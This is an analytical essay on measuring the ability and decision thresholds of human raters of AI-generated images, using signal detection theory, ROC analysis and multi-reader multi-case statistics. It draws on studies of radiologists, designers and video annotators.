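When a question about a generated image has a right answer, researchers can measure a rater's errors directly instead of inferring them from disagreement between raters. The usual tool is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, it measures separately how well a rater can tell defective images from clean ones and how much evidence the rater needs before flagging an image as defective.

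### Ability and threshold

Suppose raters check images for malformed hands. In the model that Landy describes in *Signal Detection Theory*, each image gives the rater some amount of evidence, x, that something is wrong. Malformed hands give more evidence on average than normal ones, but the amounts overlap because some faults are subtle and some normal hands look odd. The rater flags the image if x exceeds a threshold c, called the criterion.

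In the standard version, x has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 for clean images and d′ ("d prime") for defective ones. The hit rate H is the share of defective images that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean images that the rater flags:

H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. If z is the inverse of Φ, an investigator can recover both quantities from the two rates:

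d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −z(F).

A rater with a d′ of 0 can't tell defective images from clean ones, and one with a d′ of 3 and a well-placed threshold is wrong about 7% of the time. A threshold of d′/2 is neutral, because the rater misses defective images at the same rate as they flag clean ones. Psychologists call d′ the rater's sensitivity, but medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate and "specificity" for the share of clean cases that the reader correctly passes.

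Two raters with the same d′ can give very different answers. Both raters in this invented example have a d′ of 1.5.

| | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers if half the images are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient about flagging | 0.25 | 89% | 40% | 75% |
| Strict about flagging | 1.25 | 60% | 11% | 75% |

Even if both raters get the same evidence from every image, they disagree on the 30% of images whose evidence lies between 0.25 and 1.25. Their kappa is 0.46, but would be 1 if they shared a threshold. Practice at spotting bad hands would not remove this disagreement, but a clearer rule about when to flag an image might.

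The best threshold depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In Landy's formula, with natural logarithms,

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ log(share clean / share defective) + log(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ].

Suppose 5% of images are defective and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. For a d′ of 1.5, the best threshold is 2.71, at which the rater catches only 11% of the defects. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore let most defects through. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold drops to the neutral 0.75, and the rater catches 77% of defects but also flags 23% of clean images. Raters who aren't told how to weigh the two mistakes each have to decide for themselves. Landy adds that people are poor at setting thresholds when one answer is rare.

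### The ROC curve and the two-way choice

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The two raters in the example are at different points on the same curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises a rater's ability across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the normal model it equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.86 for a d′ of 1.5.

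A yes-or-no task gives only one point on the ROC curve. Investigators who want the whole curve ask for a graded score, since each step on the scale can serve as a threshold. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes collecting first a binary decision about the patient and then a score. The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one defective and one clean image in which the defective image scores higher, with ties counted as half. If three defective images score 5, 4 and 2 and three clean ones score 3, 2 and 1, the defective image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 7.5 / 9 = 0.83.

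This way of counting already suggests a link with pairwise judgments. Show a rater one defective image and one clean one, and ask which is defective. A rater with no leaning towards left or right picks the image that gives more evidence. If the clean image gives evidence t, the rater is right whenever the defective one gives more than t. The probability of that is H(t), the hit rate the rater would have with a threshold at t. Averaging over all clean images gives

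P(correct) = ∫ H(t) f(t) dt = ∫ H dF = AUC,

where f(t) is the density of the evidence from clean images. The middle step works because lowering the threshold by a small amount dt adds f(t) dt to the false-alarm rate. The integral therefore adds up the height of the ROC curve over every small step along its horizontal axis, which is the area under it. Purushothaman and Casagrande (2013), in *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses*, give this derivation in full. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit the result to David Green in 1964 and stress that it needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

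The result assumes an unbiased rater. If a rater with a d′ of 1.5 picks the right-hand image only when it gives at least one unit more evidence than the left, accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. Randomising the positions stops this bias from favouring one generator, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

Pairwise preferences have the same structure as this task. The Bradley–Terry formula replaces Φ with the logistic curve σ, and d′/√2 with the difference between two scores. An accuracy of 86% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.8 points. In a preference task, however, nobody knows which image is the right choice.

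### Radiologists and synthetic chest X-rays

A recent medical study suggests that the largest gap between what raters can see and what they report may come from their thresholds. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 320 real chest X-rays with 1,280 synthetic ones from gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The models made half of the synthetic images from a text description alone and the other half by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists judged the images one at a time, without knowing what share was synthetic.

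The radiologists recognised synthetic images 45.0% of the time and real ones 92.4% of the time. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 68.7%. But if one treats all the answers as coming from a single reader and assumes the standard model,

d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.076) = −0.12 + 1.43 = 1.31, and AUC = Φ(1.31 / √2) = 0.82.

These two figures are not in the paper. They imply that an average reader shown one real and one synthetic X-ray would identify the synthetic one about 82% of the time. With a neutral threshold, balanced accuracy would be 74%. The low hit rate therefore comes partly from readers' reluctance to call an image synthetic.

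This reluctance makes sense in a hospital, where almost every X-ray is real, but 80% of the images in the study were synthetic. The radiologists were right 54.5% of the time, and would have scored 80% by answering "synthetic" for every image.

The estimate of 0.82 depends on two assumptions, which would bias it in opposite directions if they were wrong. One is that the four radiologists shared a threshold. Averaging readers with different thresholds makes them look less able than they are. In the invented example above, the average hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 25% would suggest a d′ of 1.33, although both raters have a d′ of 1.5. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 22 dermatologists with an AI system. The dermatologists' average point fell below the system's ROC curve, but a summary curve fitted to the individual dermatologists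 had an area of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the system. These figures are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' results off a published graph.

The other assumption is that evidence varies equally for real and synthetic images. The synthetic X-rays came from two models and two methods, so they may have varied more. If the standard deviation of the evidence were 1.5 times as large for synthetic images, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give an AUC of 0.76. Macmillan and Creelman warn that no formula avoids this problem when only one point on the curve has been measured. This includes A′, a popular measure that many researchers chose because they believed it made no assumptions.

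Wang and colleagues also ran a two-way choice test. They showed each radiologist the edited X-rays that radiologist had missed, each next to the corresponding real one, and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists were right 79.1% of the time for the GPT images and 84.4% for the Gemini images. The next table combines the two models and shows each radiologist's hit rate, calculated from the number of images missed.

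| Radiologist | Edited X-rays recognised when shown alone | Correct choices in pairs, among those missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 98% |
| 2 | 30% | 92% |
| 3 | 51% | 71% |
| 4 | 12% | 69% |

Radiologist 2 recognised far fewer synthetic images than radiologist 3 when the images were shown alone, but chose much better when they were shown in pairs. This is partly because radiologist 3 had already caught more of the easy images, so the remaining ones were harder. Still, the reversal suggests that radiologist 2 could see many of the differences but wanted more evidence before calling an image synthetic.

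Thresholds don't fully explain the results, though. The standard model, applied to the published rates, predicts that radiologists would choose correctly in about 74% of all GPT pairs and 79% of all Gemini pairs, and less often among images they had already missed. They did better than both predictions. Seeing a real X-ray for comparison probably helped them notice unnatural texture, and some may have remembered the real image from the first round.

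Differences in threshold also appear in an earlier study of CT scans. Park, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, asked ten radiologists to judge 150 real and 150 synthetic images. Overall accuracy was 59.4% and kappa was only 0.11. Two radiologists were almost equally accurate, at 65.3% and 66.0%. The first called 45% of the synthetic images and 14% of the real ones synthetic, while the second called 61% and 29% synthetic. Their d′ values, calculated with the same formula as before, were 0.95 and 0.83, so they differed mostly in how readily they called an image synthetic.

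### Agreement that depends on the question

Readers who rank images similarly may still disagree when they have to answer yes or no. Kapsner, Folle and colleagues (2024), in *Lesion-conditioning of synthetic MRI-derived subtraction-MIPs of the breast*, had a research assistant, a resident and a board-certified radiologist grade 102 real and 102 synthetic breast MRI images. The readers used BI-RADS, a standard scale from 1 (nothing found) to 6 (proven cancer).

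Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same items, was 0.77 for real images and 0.85 for synthetic ones. Three random rankings give an average W of about 0.33, so these values show less agreement than they seem to. They correspond to average rank correlations between pairs of readers of about 0.66 and 0.78. Kapsner and colleagues then turned the same grades into yes-or-no answers at three different cutoffs.

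| Grades counted as "yes" | Kappa, real | Kappa, synthetic | AUC, real | AUC, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher: any lesion | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 3 or higher: potentially significant | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 4 or higher: suspicious | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Agreement on real images therefore ranges from "slight" to "moderate" on the usual labels, depending only on where the analyst cuts the scale. At the lowest cut, small differences in where readers draw the line between nothing and a harmless finding become full disagreements. The prevalence paradox also lowers kappa there, because the readers' combined verdict was "lesion" for 96 of the 102 real images, although the clinical reports recorded one in only 71. Kappa is lower still because detecting any lesion at all was harder than detecting a suspicious one, as the lower AUCs show.

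The same readers can also agree almost perfectly on one question about a set of images and hardly at all on another. Three radiologists in Wu, Kurugol and colleagues (2024), *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, looked at 200 X-rays of infants' lower legs. Half of the images were synthetic, and half showed a small fracture near the ankle that is typical of abuse. In the first session the radiologists looked for fractures, unaware that any images were synthetic. More than a month later they saw the same images in a new order and said which were real. Kappa was 0.90 and accuracy 92% for identifying fractures, compared with 0.05 and 53% for telling real images from synthetic ones.

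The next table gives each radiologist's results. The d′ values are calculated from the published counts.

| Radiologist | Fractures found | Normal images called fractured | d′ for fractures | Images called synthetic | d′ for synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 11% | 3.28 | 93% | −0.88 |
| 2 | 97% | 14% | 2.96 | 61% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 96% | 16% | 2.75 | 74% | 0.47 |

On the second question, the radiologists could see little difference between real and synthetic images and had very different thresholds. The first radiologist's negative d′ means their answers were worse than guessing. Of the 14 images this radiologist called real, 12 were synthetic, which is hard to explain by chance. All 14 showed fractures, so the radiologist may have taken a clear fracture as a sign that an image was real.

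Synthetic fractures were also easier to find. All three radiologists found every synthetic fracture but missed 4% to 8% of the real ones, and kappa for fractures was 0.96 on synthetic images and 0.84 on real ones. The breast MRI results for suspicious lesions were similar. Kapsner and colleagues suggest that their model had learned to generate textbook examples. If so, high agreement about what a synthetic image shows may mean only that the generator produces few ambiguous cases.

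### Counting readers as well as cases

A study with four radiologists says something about those four, but most researchers want to draw conclusions about radiologists in general. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples. If R readers each judge the same C cases, the variance of their average result is approximately

V_reader / R + V_case / C + V_rest / (R × C).

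V_reader measures how much readers differ overall, and V_case measures how much cases differ. V_rest includes interactions between readers and cases, such as one reader's trouble with a particular case, as well as momentary lapses. Only this last term depends on the total number of judgments. The first term shrinks only with more readers, not with more cases.

Researchers most often want to know whether readers are more accurate with one imaging technique than with another. They then need a further term, because a technique may help some readers more than others. Three methods are in common use:

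- The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method removes one case at a time and recalculates each reader's AUC. The changes give a value for each reader and case, to which the analyst applies an ordinary analysis of variance.
- The Obuchowski–Rockette method analyses the readers' AUCs themselves and allows their errors to be correlated, since all the readers saw the same cases.
- The Gallas method estimates the sources of variance directly from the scores.

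*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz as a special case of Obuchowski–Rockette. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) compares Obuchowski–Rockette with the Gallas method. For two techniques, both methods use the same test statistic, but the Gallas method lacks a constraint that keeps the estimated variance from falling below zero. When Hillis simulated two identical techniques with three readers and 50 cases, the unconstrained version produced an impossible, negative variance in about 10% of samples. Anyone comparing two nearly identical annotation interfaces with a handful of raters would face this risk.

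For yes-or-no answers, the analyst records a 1 when a reader agrees with the reference standard and a 0 otherwise, then analyses the share of ones instead of the AUC. Statisticians have adapted the Obuchowski–Rockette method to such data, and the FDA's free iMRMC software also accepts them.

Hillis and Schartz show how much the choice of readers matters. In their example, five radiologists used two kinds of MRI to look for tears in the aorta in 114 patients. The AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a new study would need 213 patients with five readers or 134 with eight. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. If the conclusions only had to cover the new study's own five readers, 126 patients would be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers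 for any general conclusion.

### Thousands of clicks from a few people

Ignoring which reader made each choice makes results look far more certain than they are. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.1% for the GPT images in their two-way choice, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.3% to 81.6%. This interval treats 894 choices as independent, but they came from four radiologists whose accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 98.4%. An interval calculated from the four individual results would run from about 53% to 100%, because four people are too few to give a precise estimate for radiologists in general.

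The same problem affects the comparison between the two models. Wang and colleagues find that radiologists chose correctly more often for Gemini images than for GPT images (p = 0.005). Yet three of the four did slightly worse on the Gemini images, and the overall difference comes from radiologist 4, who did 17 points better on them. A test on the four radiologists' differences gives a p-value above 0.5. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues use a model that allows for differences between readers, so this criticism applies only to the two-way choice.

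Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found a similar weakness in the evaluation of CheXNet, an AI system that its developers reported as significantly better than radiologists at detecting pneumonia. When the analysis allowed for variation between the four radiologists in the comparison, their summary AUC was 0.73, with a confidence interval (0.66 to 0.83) that includes the system's 0.77.

Preference data are just as vulnerable. Suppose raters choose between outputs from generators A and B, and they prefer A in 54% of choices. Assume that the overall preference for A has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across raters, and the probability of choosing A has a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs. The table shows the standard error of the 54% under several designs.

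| Design | Choices | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All choices wrongly treated as independent | 5,000 | 0.7 points |
| 5 raters, same 1,000 pairs | 5,000 | 2.4 points |
| 5 raters, same 10,000 pairs | 50,000 | 2.3 points |
| 50 raters, 100 different pairs each | 5,000 | 1.0 points |

With five raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 60%, so it is unclear whether people in general prefer A, although A's lead would look beyond doubt from the first row alone, at more than five standard errors. Using ten times as many pairs barely narrows the interval, but spreading the original 5,000 choices over 50 raters narrows it to about 52% to 56%.

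If a developer employs the same five annotators to label all its data, treating them as fixed is reasonable for predicting the remaining labels, but not for predicting what users will like.

### Where preferences have no reference standard

Signal detection carries over directly to questions with a reference standard, such as whether an image is synthetic, has a malformed hand or lacks a requested object. Developers can slip images with known answers into a rater's normal work and calculate that rater's d′ and threshold. A rater with a low d′ needs training or a different job, while one with a high d′ and an unusual threshold only needs a clearer rule. The estimates are rough, however. With 50 defective and 50 clean images, a d′ of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.95 to 2.05. Some defects, such as an unnatural skin texture, also have no sharp boundary, and developers may have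 to rely on a panel's verdict as the reference standard. (A later section discusses how panels settle such cases.)

Preference tasks have no correct answer apart from the raters' own choices. An analyst can treat the majority's choice as correct and calculate a hit rate, but the result measures conformity. For example, if 70% of people prefer the light version of each screen and 30% prefer the dark one, a rater who sincerely prefers dark and always chooses it scores 0% against the majority. A careless rater who prefers light but clicks the wrong version a quarter of the time scores 75%. Removing the rater with the lower score would make the labels more uniform but discard the more reliable rater. The first radiologist in the fracture study was wrong about which images were real, but a negative d′ on a preference task might only reflect unusual taste.

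The entry test for HPDv3 required raters to match the accepted answers on at least 16 out of 20 questions. A rater whose own preferences match those answers 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing, however carefully they choose. At 80%, the chance is about 63%. The test therefore removes careful raters who like different pictures as well as careless ones.

Forced-choice results also measure different things depending on whether there is a reference standard. If there is one, the share of correct choices estimates the AUC, which measures the rater's performance. Otherwise, the share of raters who choose image A measures how far apart the panel judges the two images to be, and does not measure how good any individual rater is at the task.

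Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) methods lose much less without a correct answer, because their variance calculations need only a number for each rater and item. An analyst can replace "agrees with the reference standard" with "chose generator A" and keep the rest of the analysis.

A pathology study shows one way to define a useful target when the reference standard is in doubt. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) estimates how often an AI system would agree with a future reader similar to the five who took part, rather than scoring the system against a consensus. These readers had marked cell nuclei with and without suggestions from an algorithm. In 19.6% of 5,188 paired judgments, a reader agreed with the AI system under one condition but not the other. The changes split almost equally between the two directions (515 and 503), and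 overall agreement was about 55% in both conditions.

Estimated agreement ranged from 41% to 65% depending on Olayinka's assumptions about the readers and the data, while the difference between the two conditions mostly stayed close to zero. For preferences, the equivalent measure is the probability that a new rater would make the same choice, which is well defined even if neither image is objectively better. Olayinka's results suggest that developers could compare two sets of rating instructions on this measure more confidently than they could state its exact level.

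## What training and professional expertise change

The radiologists in the infant fracture study found fractures reliably but could barely tell synthetic X-rays from real ones. Their profession had taught them to recognise injuries, which is a different skill from recognising generated images. When researchers recruit "experts" to judge generated images, they may mean people who work in a relevant profession, have been trained in the rating task, or have looked at many generated images. Any of these kinds of experience could make raters agree more, change which outputs they choose, or both.

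### Instructions and worked examples for video raters

Zhang and colleagues tested how training affects the way people compare generated videos. Laboratory recruits judged 2,000 pairs of videos from five generators on six criteria, with five people judging each pair. Before training, they had only a one-line question for each criterion. Training added written guidelines and worked examples, which broke each criterion into two or three points. For video quality, for example, raters had to consider how realistic the video looked and how attractive its frames were. Experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers also received training and judged the same pairs.

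The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the laboratory raters, in panels that mixed them with crowd workers, and among the crowd workers alone.

| Criterion | Laboratory raters, before → after training | Mixed panels, before → after training | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 → 0.339 | 0.185 → 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 → 0.288 | 0.131 → 0.340 | 0.369 |
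| Motion | 0.164 → 0.321 | 0.088 → 0.338 | 0.249 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.145 → 0.236 | 0.069 → 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethics | 0.055 → 0.107 | −0.057 → 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Overall preference | 0.195 → 0.284 | 0.167 → 0.281 | 0.297 |

Training raised agreement on every criterion, but agreement remained low. Before training, alpha on all six criteria was lower in the mixed panels than within either group. The untrained raters therefore shared some understanding of the questions, but it differed from the crowd workers'. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the poor early results mainly to raters misreading the criteria.

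Training also changed some of the rankings. Gen2 came first on every criterion in all three sets of judgments, but in matching the prompt, Videocrafter2 fell from second place to last and Latte rose from fourth to second. If one ignores ties and treats the published scores as Bradley–Terry strengths, untrained raters preferred Videocrafter2 to Latte about 55% of the time, and trained raters about 32%. On overall preference, the bottom three generators reversed their order, although their scores were close both times.

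The guidelines may explain part of the change. For the match with the prompt, they covered the types and numbers of objects and the visual style, but not whether the requested action took place. Two raters who had disagreed about how much a missing action matters could now agree by ignoring it.

After training, the laboratory raters ranked the generators in the same order as the crowd workers on all six criteria. This is good evidence that different groups of people produce the same ranking when they follow the guidelines. It is weaker evidence that the new ranking is more accurate, because both groups received the same guidelines. Six of the paper's authors were also annotators, and people who know guidelines well tend to apply them consistently.

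The rise in agreement on overall preference is harder to interpret. Raters could follow their own taste, but under the guidelines they also had to consider the other five criteria. If ordinary viewers don't weigh those criteria the same way, training could make the labels more reliable but less valid as a measure of what viewers like.

### Four rounds of feedback

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 20 graduate-level annotators to score generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. The annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 separately on physical realism and on how well it followed the instruction, filled in a short checklist, and wrote down their evidence. Reviewers compared the answers with the scoring rules and gave feedback on disagreements. The training had four rounds, each with 100 practice videos.

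The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the share of comparisons in which two annotators were at least two points apart.

| Round | Same score | Within one point | Average difference | Two or more points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 76.2% | 0.98 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 78.1% | 0.97 | 21.9% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 81.2% | 0.85 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 52.9% | 92.1% | 0.58 | 7.9% |

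Large disagreements became much rarer. But almost three quarters of the rise in exact agreement came in the fourth round, and an easier set of videos in that round would have had the same effect. The percentages also include agreement by chance. Suppose two annotators learn to avoid extreme scores, and each gives 60% of videos a 3, 15% a 2, 15% a 4, 5% a 1 and 5% a 5. They would match on 41% of videos even if their scores were unrelated.

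By the end, the annotators had also seen up to 400 generated videos. This experience alone may explain some of the improvement, and the researchers report no comparison group that watched the same videos without feedback. The gain also may not have carried over fully to the finished training set, for which three AI models proposed scores and the annotators revised the average. Two people who start from the same draft score are likely to give similar final scores, whatever their training.

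### Sharper perception or a shared convention

Training raises agreement when it helps raters notice more faults or teaches them a common rule for scoring the faults they already notice. The RoboJudge rules contain several conventions that a newcomer could not guess. For example, a video of a robot smoothly carrying out the wrong task can still earn full marks for physical realism. In one benchmark video, a robot fails to pack an object and receives a 4 for realism and a 2 for following the instruction. An untrained rater might well have lowered both scores.

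The two effects can look similar in the signal detection model from the previous section. In this invented example, two raters check videos for a fault that appears in half of the videos, and their perceptual errors are independent.

| | Ability (d′) | Thresholds | Kappa | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Same ability, shared rule | 1.5 | 0.75 for both | 0.30 | 77% |
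| Better ability, separate rules | 1.75 | 0.375 and 1.375 | 0.29 | 78% |

Kappa rises by about the same amount either way, so a researcher who knows only the kappas can't tell what the training achieved.

Two AI models that Ma and colleagues tested as automated judges ordered videos about equally well for physical realism but used the scale differently. The scores from Gemini-3.7-Flash and Seed-2.1-Lite had similar correlations with the human scores, at 0.61 and 0.59. Yet Gemini gave exactly the human score on only 24.5% of videos, compared with 38.5% for Seed, and its average squared error was twice as large. If the human annotators also began with different ways of using the scale, feedback could have raised their exact agreement without helping them notice more faults.

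To test whether training improves perception or only teaches rules, researchers could measure each rater's d′ and threshold on videos with known faults, before and after training. Some faults should be of kinds the guidelines don't mention, because better perception might help raters detect these too, while memorised rules would not.

### Automated judges and professional designers

Professional skill may lead people to choose different winners even when it does not make them agree more. Zhu and colleagues provide indirect evidence in *TASTE*, which tested how well nine existing models predicted the majority choice of each panel of five designers. Guessing would be right half the time. Three of the models were scoring models for images, and the other six were open-weight vision-language models that received the design brief and both images and picked the better one.

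HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on contractors' choices, had the best result at 54.3%. PickScore, trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, reached 52.2%. The vision-language models scored between 50.9% and 53.9%. Larger models had no clear advantage, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did as well as the version four times its size.

The next table compares HPSv2.1 with the largest Qwen model on each criterion.

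| Criterion | HPSv2.1 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mood and tone | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Overall preference, description panel | 57.7% | 55.1% |
| Color harmony | 57.1% | 53.1% |
| Overall preference, aesthetics panel | 56.1% | 59.3% |
| Color accuracy | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Correct text | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| Spatial accuracy | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| Typographic craft | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Visual hierarchy | 48.7% | 48.2% |

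With 480 pairs per criterion, each figure has a margin of error of at least 4.5 points. Even so, both models did better on mood and overall preference than on typography and visual hierarchy, which are closer to a designer's professional knowledge. The models' low scores on correct text are more surprising. Designers agreed most on this criterion, so disagreement among them can't be the main reason for those scores.

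Part of the failure is unrelated to design. The researchers showed each pair to the vision-language models in both orders and counted a verdict as half right if the model chose the same position both times. Qwen3-VL-32B did this on 46% of pairs. Its overall score implies that it matched the designers on about 57% of the remaining pairs. Across all six models, accuracy on consistent verdicts ranged from 55% to 66%.

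Zhu and colleagues compare these results with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, the rate at which one designer matches the panel's majority. This ceiling is too high because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. In a 3–2 split, three of the five designers match it by definition. If one removes a designer's vote and compares it with the other four, a designer on the winning side of a 3–2 split faces a tie, and one on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other design. Counting ties as half, the published shares of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits give

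0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60.

An individual designer therefore matches the rest of the panel on only about 60% of pairs. A sixth designer would match the majority of the original five about 61% of the time, assuming that support for the winning design varies between pairs according to a beta distribution fitted to the same splits. These calculations are not in the paper. They make the existing models look less poor, since HPSv2.1 is 4 points above chance and another designer would be only about 11 points above.

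Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on the designers' choices, and it matched the designers' choices 61.1% of the time, about as often as another designer would. The figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of several versions tested on the same validation data. Even so, the designers' choices contain a pattern that a model can learn and that the older reward models mostly miss.

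Those reward models may predict designers' choices badly because designers prefer different images from the contractors and web users whose choices trained the models, or because the subject matter differs. HPSv2.1 learned mainly from pictures without layouts or long text, so it might predict ordinary people's choices between posters just as badly. Asking people with no design training to judge the same *TASTE* pairs would test this.

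### Stronger models and questions with right answers

The *TASTE* test did not include the leading closed models. Results from other tests suggest that those models can equal or beat individual experts on factual questions about images, but those results don't show how well the models would match designers' preferences.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models and five human experts questions about the content, quality, authenticity and safety of images, most of them generated. Gemini-3-Pro was about eight percentage points more accurate overall than the best expert. On questions about image content, it scored 91.0% and the best expert scored 80.6%. Much of that gap comes from one category that requires outside knowledge, where the expert scored 62%. Without that category, the scores work out at about 91% for the model and 85% for the expert.

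Qwen3-VL-32B, one of several models tested in both studies, answered 90.1% of the questions about image content correctly, where guessing would give 27%, but matched the *TASTE* designers only 53.6% of the time. Its difficulty with *TASTE* therefore doesn't come from a general inability to understand images. The remaining explanations are that the model doesn't share the designers' taste, or that the designers' tastes differ too much for any model to predict their choices.

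The RoboJudge results fall in between. The human scores in that benchmark have a firmer basis than a single opinion, because one annotator scored each video, a second reviewed the scores and an expert settled the result. GPT-5.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.73 for following instructions but only 0.49 for physical realism, and matched them exactly on 41% of ratings. A much smaller model that Ma and colleagues trained on about 25,000 scores matched them on 47%. That is not far below the 53% agreement between annotators at the end of the annotators' own training, although the videos were different.

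As with *TASTE*, earlier training on human scores for other material helped little. VideoScore2, trained on annotators' scores of general videos, correlated at only 0.20 with the human scores across both questions, while GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.62. Stronger general models might therefore also improve on the 54.3% for *TASTE*, but the published results don't include such a test.

Automated scores for design deserve caution until someone tests them against designers' judgments. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single AI judge to compare award-winning designs with images that six generators produced from the same briefs. All six generators scored below the award winners for originality, but one of them, ArtArk, had a higher overall average than the winners. ArtArk may have overtaken professional designers, or the AI judge may apply different criteria from an award jury. The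 benchmark's code is in a repository under the ArtArk name, which is another reason to check the result with human designers.

### Judging for someone else

Professional skill may matter more when raters have to work out what another person would like. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts an image generator to an individual user from a few images the user liked or disliked. Fifteen people with experience in visual design saw the user's history and compared PrefGen's images with those of other methods, choosing the one that better fitted both the prompt and that user's taste. Against each rival method, they chose PrefGen's image in more than 63% of comparisons.

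The result is evidence that experienced designers recognise the style that PrefGen tries to reproduce. It provides little evidence about their own preferences, because the task required them to set those aside. An expert who dislikes bright, blocky pictures should still choose one for a user whose history is full of them.

This kind of task is also closer to having a right answer than ordinary preference rating. A researcher could hold back some of a user's real choices and count how often each rater predicts them. The real user histories from Pick-a-Pic that Mo and colleagues use would suit this test. If designers predicted a stranger's choices better than other people did, their professional skill would have improved validity, whether or not they agreed more with one another.

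### Tuning medical generators on clinical judgment

Professional knowledge matters in medical imaging because a picture can look convincing and still show a disease incorrectly. *CRAFT* (2026) presents a tuning method for medical image generators. It credits Sun and colleagues (2023) with using feedback directly from pathologists, and describes later work that automates the feedback. *CRAFT* uses a vision-language model to score images. Its rewards cover consistency with a visual description, clinical criteria, how well the images distinguish diagnoses, and similarity of meaning.

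*Doctor Approved* (2025) applies a related idea to images of skin disease. A checklist sets out what an image of each condition should show. A reward model learns to predict the probability that an image satisfies every item, with the loss

loss = Σ (y − R(x, c))²,

where y is 1 if the image x passes the whole checklist for condition c and 0 if it does not, and R is the model's prediction. The researchers also tuned the generator directly on preference pairs, with a method similar to Diffusion-DPO.

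A checklist lets a clinician's knowledge inform the generator's training even if someone else rates the images, but requiring an image to pass every item makes the label sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose there are five items and a rater gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently. A fully correct image then passes only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, while an image with one fault passes about 4% of the time. Most errors would be correct images that the rater rejects.

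Other recent medical work replaces general appeal with narrower goals. *MedicalDPO* (2026) tunes a model that converts CT scans into PET scans, using preferences that reflect the position, intensity and shape of structures. *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) argues that its way of combining several structured rewards works better than adding them together.

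If such tuning improves a generator, clinical skill may not be the reason, because ordinary raters with the same checklist might have produced equally useful labels. To test this convincingly, researchers could tune separate copies of one generator on equal numbers of labels from clinicians, other trained raters and an automated judge, then have different clinicians assess the results without knowing which labels each copy was tuned on.

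### Separating expertise from working conditions

It is often unfair to compare experts with other raters because the two groups work under different conditions. The *TASTE* designers each spent about 13 or 16 hours making 1,920 or 2,400 comparisons, an average of around 24 seconds per comparison, including time to learn the task. Raters averaged under 10 seconds in the two sample tasks from *HPSv3*. The designers earned about $90 an hour, or roughly 60 cents per comparison. Zhang and colleagues paid their crowd workers 5 cents to compare a pair of videos on all six criteria.

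*TASTE* and HPDv2 also differ in their items and instructions. *TASTE* uses four strong generators, whose outputs are harder to separate than those in older datasets. Its designers judged one criterion at a time, using criteria drawn from interviews with the same pool of designers. More time and familiar criteria should raise agreement, while outputs that are hard to separate should lower it. Because of these differences, the fact that the designers agreed less than the HPDv2 contractors is no evidence that professional skill makes people disagree.

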